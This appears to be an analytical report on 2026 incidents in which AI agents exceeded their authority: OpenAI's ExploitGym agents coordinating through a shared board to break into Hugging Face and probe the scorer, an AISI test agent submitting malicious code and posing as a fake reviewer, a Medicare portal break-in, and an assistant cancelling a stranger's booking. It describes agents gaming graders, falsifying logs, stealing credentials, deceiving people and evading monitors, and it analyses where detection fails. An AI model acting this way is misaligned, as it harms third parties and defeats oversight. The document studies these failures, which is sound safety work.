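Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a flag, a piece of secret data that proves it succeeded. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. They included these impossible tasks by mistake, because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable.

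OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of the board's opening, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting it, but some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Most of the cheating projects that followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, were attempts to get past this nonexistent check. According to OpenAI, these projects did not improve the agents' scores.

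In the earlier worked example, the agent had a 40% chance of success without the second cluster. If the task is impossible, that chance falls to zero, and an agent that doesn't mind breaking rules will find taking the cluster worthwhile at any risk short of certainty. Such an agent also has no natural stopping point, since it can never finish the task honestly.

Investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's own timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an agent that inferred Hugging Face might host solutions to the test and broke in to cheat the evaluation. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. The investigators had AI analysts label the reasons given by 100 agents that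 joined during the busiest hour, and found that most had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the test | 89 |
| A general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
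| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the top two rows are too close together to settle the disagreement. But METR had access to the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face did not, and its explanation fits the scale of the attack better. An agent looking for one answer can stop when it finds it, while an agent trying to understand a scorer it has never seen can always find another server to search, especially since the scorer might not even be at Hugging Face.

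Training may also have taught the research model to treat obstacles this way. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI reviewed one training run and found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. The ExploitGym agents also became more likely to find and use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

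### How strangers divided the work

About ten hours after the board opened, another agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself. It had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of the board's findings and let it take over the research. The successor became the board's main organiser, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR looked at, nine had at some point worked on something that traced back to the successor's orders.

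Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to break into with easier versions. They built many but never got the test to use one. Others tried to learn how the scorer worked or to interfere with it. Some agents also altered parts of the records of their actions to try to mislead the scorer.

The agents soon developed rules for working together. A project could have an owner, and agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. Some set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. Once, a file belonging to an absent agent disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission, so it announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored it, and the owner later thanked it.

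The agents also often failed to cooperate. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and took the silence as consent. Another ignored repeated requests to pause and kept blocking the other agents' queue on Hugging Face's servers. The agents had not found a general way to beat the scorer by 13 July. But METR thinks they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a lot of time.

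#### Volunteers

Some of this progress depended on agents that were willing to ruin their own runs. An agent could not normally study the scorer, because the scorer started only after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. The board let an agent arrange for information to reach the others after it shut down, but doing so did not benefit the agent and might spoil its own score.

Other experiments were riskier. One agent agreed to try something that might permanently crash its machine and promised to report back. It never did, and within ten minutes the others were warning each other not to repeat the test. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers whose budgets had nearly run out, and sometimes pressured them. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that its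 gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. The investigators are not certain that it went through with the experiment.

Many of the agents that volunteered believed that they had already seen their flag in a way that would disqualify them, so they had little to lose, and one concluded "Sacrifice rational". Agents that still hoped to pass were sometimes more careful. The agent that first suggested sending back information about the scorer set up its own attempt, decided that the risk to its task was too high, and deleted the attempt minutes before submitting.

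But agents with something to lose also helped others. Agents routinely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. The investigators saw very few explicit trades and did not notice agents trying to benefit from the board without contributing. Training for teamwork is a plausible explanation, though METR could not investigate it.

### What the agents knew, and which of them refused

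The agents generally understood that they were exceeding their instructions. METR had AI classifiers check a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their own or others' behaviour as unintended. None of them concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

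Agents also treated messages from one another as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that set out to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its instructions did not cover this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to approve the attack either.

A few agents refused to take part. METR describes one that recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away" from the board, including one that wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

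Other agents set themselves narrower limits. One found a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, but it kept using other stolen credentials. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. Although 38148c had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's private files, it vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system.

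These scruples rarely changed what happened. An agent that quit removed only one participant out of hundreds, and no agent told a human. METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few warned other agents on the message board instead.

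As far as the investigators could tell, the agents seldom wrote about hiding from people. But they tried to get past automated security checks that blocked their next step, and at least one disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. So an agent with no long-term plan may still deceive if that helps it take the next step.

### How far does "unplanned" fit?

Neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent that wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake, or for any purpose after the test. In that sense the attack was unplanned. However, METR lists twelve types of behaviour that it searched for across the transcripts, and a desire for power or lasting access is not among them, so an agent with such a desire might have gone unnoticed.

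The agents planned ahead. They ran projects for days, appointed successors and gathered tools before they knew what they would use them for. According to OpenAI, some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted the change as it happened: "Task originally exploit challenge; we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

This case is hard to judge by the test of whether an acquisition would still be useful to the agent after its task had ended. A Hugging Face password was useless to an agent whose run was over, but other agents could still use it. The board preserved findings and passwords, so the group could pursue a project for longer than any one member's run. The volunteers' behaviour suggests that some agents also cared about what happened after their own runs ended.

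Some of OpenAI's agents risked their scores to make other agents' tasks easier. Barak and Edelman's argument had seemed to rule this out, because it holds that agents rewarded task by task won't give up a score now for easier tasks later. The agents' behavior does not refute the argument, since many of those that took the risk thought their scores were already lost, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. But it suggests that teamwork can lead an agent to pursue benefits beyond its own run, even if nobody trains it on long-term goals.

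"Unplanned" fits the early acquisitions, such as the attempt to reach a few missing spreadsheet files. It fits less well by 11 July, when two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. By then the agents were accumulating power as a resource, though they were doing so for a group of test-takers and over days instead of years.

When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, one assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait, while another told the board that its stolen credential no longer worked. Other agents had returned to Artifactory and obtained administrator credentials again, and by 19 July agents had gone deeper into OpenAI's own systems.

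### How unusual were the conditions?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The agents were also taking a hacking test, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

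OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. METR did not check this result. The reduction also matters less when many agents run at once. If one agent in a hundred would break into another company's servers under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction leaves one in ten thousand, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this test alone.

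The research model was also unusual in that OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration, only a few staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. This makes the incident weaker evidence about the agents customers use. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, although here it had reduced safeguards. One of these agents repeated the break-in on a different Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset.

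The hacking test also cannot explain how the behaviour began, because the agents that tried to escape their sandbox and left the first notes in May were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein file.

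## How often do agents take more than they were given?

Nobody has measured how often AI agents take more than people gave them in ordinary use. Almost all the documented cases come from tests and training, where developers keep searchable records. But the 2026 cases involved models from several companies, so the Hugging Face break-in did not reflect a problem unique to one developer's system. Most of the other cases were much smaller. Often an agent used an exposed access key or got around a block on a website, and obtained a few files.

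### A hacking test with open internet access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a routine hacking evaluation on 25 July 2026, twelve days after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents. Over the next three days, some of AISI's AI agents targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, carried out to compare two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks).

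OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, describes the task in more detail (OpenAI, 2026). Each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Its prompt listed the networks it could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what else they could do with it. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

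AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Willison (2026) reproduces the sequence from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words connected with its exercise. It found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, and submitted a supposed crash fix that contained malicious code. It then used invented names to email the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It also hid instructions in a bug report for somebody's AI coding tool to carry out.

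When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It planned to post the review a few minutes after the denial so that the two would not look coordinated. It then thanked the reviewer. A human maintainer rejected the code.

The agent gained only brief access to a sealed environment, where a suspicious member of the public had opened the malicious code. But it was trying to get much more, since malicious code in a public project can reach everyone who installs the software. It needed only a flag from a simulated network. AISI found no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and no technical barrier would have stopped it if they had not been. AISI is still unsure when, or whether, the agent realised that it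 was dealing with real people.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agent did less. It used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside internet services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, but the setup did not work.

AISI had deliberately connected these agents to the internet, so none of them broke out of a sandbox. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts, so what one agent acquired remained useful to others, as at Hugging Face.

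### Agents that were online by mistake

On 29 July, Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, told OpenAI about a different kind of incident. Irregular had told the models in its tests that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one test, the made-up name of the target happened to match the address of a real website. The model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for operating it. OpenAI believes the model mistook the site for part of the exercise.

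This counts as unplanned acquisition, since nobody had authorised the model to enter that website. But it is weak evidence that the model was willing to exceed its permissions, because an agent that believes it is offline has good reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the simulation. A working barrier between the test and the internet would prevent this mistake, unlike training agents to respect limits.

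Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins a few days earlier, which it found by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. During security tests, a configuration error gave its models internet access and they entered three organisations' systems, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network*. AAP, an Australian news agency, also noted the resemblance to Irregular's error.

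Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during tests in May, according to The Insider, in *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. It guessed login credentials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The Insider counts Google as at least the fourth large developer this year, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to acknowledge that one of its models had entered real systems.

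### Looking up a statistic

All the agents at AISI and Irregular were doing hacking exercises, so their behaviour may reflect the task more than any general habit. A break-in at an Australian government website is more informative, because the agent responsible was supposed to look up a published figure.

In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. To teach the model to find and analyse public information, OpenAI gave it research questions like those users might ask. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). While searching, the agent found a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

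An Australian Medicare portal gives researchers access to aggregate data. On 18 June it blocked some of an OpenAI agent's requests for information, and the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent then ran commands on the service, retrieved aggregate statistics, internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The break-in may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

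The agent needed one statistic for its task and ended up able to run commands on a government service. Like the administrator's password in the billing example, its route gave it much more access than it needed. The agent did not have to break out of anything, because it already had an internet connection for its web research.

In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed several government sites in ways they were not authorised to. The other three cases were milder:

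- **Victorian Department of Health.** Agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. They retrieved survey statistics and details of how the system was set up. OpenAI is unsure how much of this the public was meant to see.
- **New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research.** A public crime map supplies credentials to any browser that uses it. A model made requests through the map, and the system returned internal logs and settings as well as statistics.
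- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.** Agents tried to get past access controls and failed. The material they did download seems to have been public.

A few days before OpenAI published these details, Marles described the activity at the three agencies as apparently "entirely normal". That description fits downloading public statistics, but not trying to bypass access controls.

### More than 100 notices

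The Australian cases came to light because OpenAI began searching its old training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face break-in. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls without authorisation or made the organisation's services less available. Some of the websites involved belong to governments and universities, partly because research agents look for authoritative sources.

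The total is hard to interpret. OpenAI sends a notice when in doubt, and it stresses that a notice does not mean a model compromised a system or saw private information. But the company was still working through about 50 petabytes of records, month by month, and expected to find more cases. After the first month of this search, it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face case.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the kinds of behaviour the notices cover, which include bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials and injecting commands into a website's software. The list also includes "agent spam", OpenAI's term for posts on other people's websites that somebody may have to clean up. Agent spam is a nuisance, but it has little to do with acquiring power, since the agent may not gain anything it can use.

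Some small acquisitions are hard to distinguish from clutter. Independent researchers traced OpenAI's agents to a dozen more websites (Fortune, 2026). On a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages, many about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Like Artifactory, the wiki and the text-sharing sites gave the agents a place to communicate that nobody had offered them.

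The researchers also found that agents had reused other people's access keys to query an FBI database of public crime figures. Almost anyone can get a key to this database. The agents had got around a restriction on automated use, but they had not hacked any private FBI records.

In these cases, agents mostly took access, credentials and files, and none is known to have taken money. The clearest seizure of computing power is still the rented Modal machine in the Hugging Face attack, which the agents took mainly to reach the internet. On the scale of severity from a borrowed credential to lasting control over humanity, most of the cases are at the bottom. The Medicare portal case is somewhat higher, and the Hugging Face attack is well above the rest.

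### Cases from ordinary work

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a small incident from everyday use. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that the system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

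The harm was trivial, but nobody had asked the assistant to hack anything or told it that it was being tested. Like the agent at the Medicare portal, it looked for a way around an obstacle and used whatever it found.

Some broader evidence comes from OpenAI, which uses one of its models to monitor its internal coding agents and raise an alert when their behaviour seems to conflict with what people wanted. The monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in the five months to March 2026, according to Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system, and none at the highest level.

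That is fewer than one moderate alert in 10,000 runs. But an agent that quietly used a password it had found might not trigger a moderate alert, and the monitor may have missed some serious cases. The figure also predates the models involved in the summer's incidents.

One later model behaved much worse during ordinary work. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a model its staff had been using internally had repeatedly tried to break out of its sandboxes and get around restrictions, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. OpenAI withdrew the model while it developed better safeguards. The low alert rate up to March is therefore a poor guide to how later models behave, even at the same company and on similar work.

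### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a rate for ordinary use

The available figures differ enormously, partly because they count different things:

| What the figure counts | Frequency | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsanctioned actions at AISI in July | 10 in 122 (about 8%) | Hacking task, open internet, filters off |
| Attempts to cheat in other AISI tests | 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests of the models' abilities |
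| Organisations that Anthropic's models entered | 3 in 141,006 test sessions | Security tests, some connected to the internet by mistake |
| Moderate alerts in OpenAI's internal coding | About 1,000 in tens of millions of runs | Everyday programming, plus deliberate tests of the monitor |

The rates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about a thousand or more. AISI's July evaluation had almost every condition that might raise the rate. The agents' job was to attack computer systems, so they were supposed to look for weaknesses, and the filters that might have stopped them were off. In some runs AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI cautions that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

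The figure is also unreliable as an estimate for AISI's own test. Even if the 122 runs had been independent, 10 cases would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and tokens that others had left behind, so one agent's decision to leave its accounts open could turn one case into several.

Rates also differ widely between models, which an average across them doesn't show. About one Mythos 5 run in five contained an unsanctioned action, compared with one GPT-5.6 Sol run in 35 and none of the 44 runs with other models. But in the cheating figures that Zvi cites, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model related to Mythos 5, so the ranking seems to depend partly on the test.

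Anthropic's figure has the opposite problem, because a model that never had a connection to the outside world could not have entered anyone's systems, whatever it would have done with one. The count of three organisations in 141,006 sessions therefore depends as much on how often Anthropic's test environments failed as on how its models behave.

A run in ordinary use is probably safer than a run in AISI's test, although people give agents real passwords and a working internet connection, and few read the records afterwards. Ordinary use also involves far more runs, so there could be many incidents even at a very low rate.

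### The conditions that recur

Many of the cases began with an obstacle. The fitness class was full, the Medicare portal rejected a request, and some of AISI's agents thought their task had no legitimate solution.

The best numerical evidence on impossible tasks comes from the Hugging Face agents' message board, where a task that no OpenAI model had ever solved was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This somewhat overstates the effect, because agents would ask for help with hard tasks even if they didn't intend to cheat. Agents can also exceed their limits when a task is possible, as they did in some of AISI's runs despite having the instructions they needed to finish the task properly.

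How much an agent takes also depends on whether it keeps trying after a refusal. The Mythos 5 agent kept up its campaign on GitHub for about a day and a half. During a long run, an agent may also exceed its permissions partly because it has lost track of a restriction it respected earlier. OpenAI found that the model it had withdrawn became less reliable at remembering its instructions as a run went on, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Changes to its training that addressed this made it behave better on extended tasks.

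The agents also needed an opportunity, which in many cases was a key, token or login that a person or another agent had left exposed. Exploiting it often took little skill. This suggests that such acquisitions could become more common if companies give agents wider access or leave more credentials exposed, as well as if models improve.

#### Comparing models under controlled conditions

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far such behaviour depends on the model. They scored 13 models on three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. Misaligned motive includes power-seeking and "curiosity", which they define as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. They multiplied the three scores, so a model with a near-zero score on one factor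 would get a low combined score even if the others were high.

They then placed the models in 20 simulated scenarios, with 20 variations of each. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective without a second, monitoring model detecting it. The total scores predicted the models' average failure rates well, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). For individual scenarios the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

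Capability alone did not explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its ability to evade the monitor. They also compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found that reasoning made the models more capable but also strengthened their misaligned motives.

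The study supports the idea that developers can make a capable model that is less inclined to overreach. It is weaker evidence of how often agents overreach in practice. The scenarios involve harmful objectives, whereas the agent at the Medicare portal was looking for a spending figure. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario from the same kinds of behaviour that go into the score, so we would expect some correlation. They compared models rather than solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task, so their results can't show how much an obstacle raises the risk.

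#### Would clearer instructions help?

AISI thinks its agents may have overstepped partly because it never told them not to use the open internet against real people. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. Writing one takes almost no effort, and it might have prevented some of the 19 actions.

But agents often exceed limits they understand. The Medicare portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests. And when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in AISI's other tests, at least half the time it noticed the restriction and broke it anyway.

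## Would anyone notice in time?

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before their agents broke into Hugging Face. Noticing an acquisition in time takes four steps. A person or system has to record a signal, and people have to see it, understand what it means, and act while that still makes a difference. A careless agent leaves traces in logs and bills, so the sceptics' premise that careless acquisitions are visible mostly concerns the first step. The other three depend on the people who run the agents.

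### OpenAI's alerts, in order

The earliest known sighting was around 26 May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in Artifactory, the company's service for installing software. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Several people at OpenAI knew some of what the agents were doing, so The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* overstates slightly when it describes the agents as hacking for two months without anyone realising what they were doing.

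On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about something scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym hacking test and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. Although the responders understood much of what was happening, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI does not give their reasons. One plausible explanation is that network scanning looked like normal behavior for an agent in a hacking test.

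The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that could run commands, and concluded that the whole service was compromised. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the login that all the agents had shared. They also blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access.

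These measures addressed a software weakness but not the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents' first attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed, but the agents regained internet access less than 48 hours after the service came online.

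Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI had AI systems that read agents' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but used them mainly on its internal coding agents and much less on research models in training and testing.

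Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about unusual account and permission activity in Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took full control of the machine running Artifactory and created a new administrator account.

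OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. It has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

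### A faster response at AISI

A week later, AISI contained its own incident within an hour of noticing it. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network commonly used to hide where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a public software project. To contain the incident, they ended every run and isolated the machines.

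AISI had some advantages at this point. Malicious code in a stranger's project is much harder to mistake for part of a test than a network scan is. OpenAI had also published its disclosure a week earlier, which probably made it seem more likely that an agent had acted on its own.

But AISI took about three days to notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected the traffic only after the fact. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment soon enough.

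| Case | Recorded? | Seen? | Understood? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Yes | Yes, by one team | Unclear | Not enough to stop it |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Yes | Yes | Largely | No, the test continued |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Yes | Yes | As a software flaw | Partly, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| OpenAI, during the Hugging Face attack | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Yes | Yes | By the next day | Yes, after five and a half hours |
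| AISI, 28 July | Yes | After about three days | Within an hour | Within an hour |
| Medicare portal, June | Yes | Only in a later search of old records | Later | Later |

Every case in the table was recorded, partly because an unrecorded case could hardly have been included. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mainly struggled to interpret what its staff had seen and to decide that it was serious enough to stop the test. More sensitive monitoring alone would not have solved that problem.

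People outside the two organisations needed to understand less in order to intervene. Hugging Face locked the intruders out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked them to its test. The maintainer who rejected the AISI agent's code only had to recognise that the code was bad, and didn't need to know who had written it.

### Why long campaigns are easier to catch

An agent that takes many unauthorised actions gives people many chances to notice. Suppose people have a 1% chance of noticing each action, independently of the others. The chance that nobody notices any of *n* actions is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that someone notices at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 99.3% for 500 actions.

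Suppose there is also a 10% chance that nobody is watching the channel the agent uses, in which case all its actions go unseen. The chance of noticing falls to 0.9 × 99.3%, or about 89%.

| Number of actions | Chance that someone notices, if people watch the channel | Chance with a 10% risk that nobody watches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 57% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 89% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 90% |

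Because of the blind spot, the chance of noticing can't rise above 90%, however many actions the agent takes. In a long campaign, the blind spot accounts for nearly all the remaining risk that nobody notices. It hardly matters for a single act, which people would almost certainly miss anyway.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions in the Hugging Face attack over roughly four and a half days, or around 160 an hour. If OpenAI had had an independent 1% chance of noticing each action, it would on average have noticed one within 40 minutes, and the chance of missing all 17,600 would have been practically zero. OpenAI did miss them all, so either the chance per action was far lower or the company had a blind spot that covered the whole attack. Its limited monitoring of research models suggests the latter.

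People may also notice an attack too late. If OpenAI had a one in 10,000 chance of noticing each action, it would have had about an 83% chance of noticing at least one over the whole attack. But the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in several clusters. At a steady pace, they would have taken about 2,100 actions in that time, and OpenAI would have had only about a 19% chance of noticing any of them.

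#### Blind spots in judgment

The calculation counts an action as noticed when it draws someone's attention, but people can also share mistaken assumptions at later steps, such as when they interpret the action. If the staff on call believe that network scans are normal in a hacking test, they will probably dismiss the tenth scan for the same reason as the first, so ten alerts give them little more than one chance to understand the problem.

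A second, independent observer helps more than extra alerts of the same kind. If two channels each have a 10% chance of being unwatched, and the two risks are unrelated, the chance that both are unwatched is 1%. Hugging Face was such an observer, with its own staff and its own reasons to look for intruders. But if an agent takes something inside its developer's systems, there may be no outside victim to notice.

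#### How much did OpenAI monitor?

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

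The reviewers also estimated that OpenAI monitored between 75% and 94% of its internal agent traffic from models at the level of GPT-5.5 or above. How serious this gap is depends on which actions go unmonitored. Suppose 75% of actions are monitored, a campaign takes 500 actions, and each monitored action has a 1% chance of being noticed. If the unmonitored quarter is scattered at random across all agents' actions, someone notices the campaign about 98% of the time. If it consists of whole projects, the figure falls to about 75%, because a quarter of campaigns are entirely unmonitored.

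### The cases nobody knows about

The public record includes only incidents that somebody noticed. METR has documented 44 in which large developers' agents went against users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That number is a minimum, and the documented cases probably overrepresent noisy, clumsy or long-lasting behaviour.

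Noticing in time also depends on companies' willingness to report incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic US representative, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

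Some cases went unnoticed at first. OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in only when it searched its old records, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. These searches can partly correct the bias towards cases that were noticed at the time, since an agent that escaped attention in June may be easy to find in September, when investigators know what to look for. They can't find behaviour that left no record, or left one that looks innocent.

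Correcting the cases that people find can make the bias worse. Suppose a company has 110 faulty agents, of which 100 are careless and 10 conceal what they do. It catches 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the concealing ones. Only one of the 91 agents it catches was concealing its behaviour, so the company might conclude that concealment is very rare. If it then removes all 91, it has 10 careless agents and 9 concealing ones left. The share of faulty agents that conceal what they do has risen from 9% to 47%, even though none of the remaining agents has changed its behaviour.

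The company is still better off with 19 faulty agents than with 110. But its experience is now a worse guide to those that remain, and it could learn little from a month with no detected problems after the removals. Retraining could make things worse if it taught some agents to avoid getting caught rather than respect limits, like the earlier coding agent that falsified its error logs.

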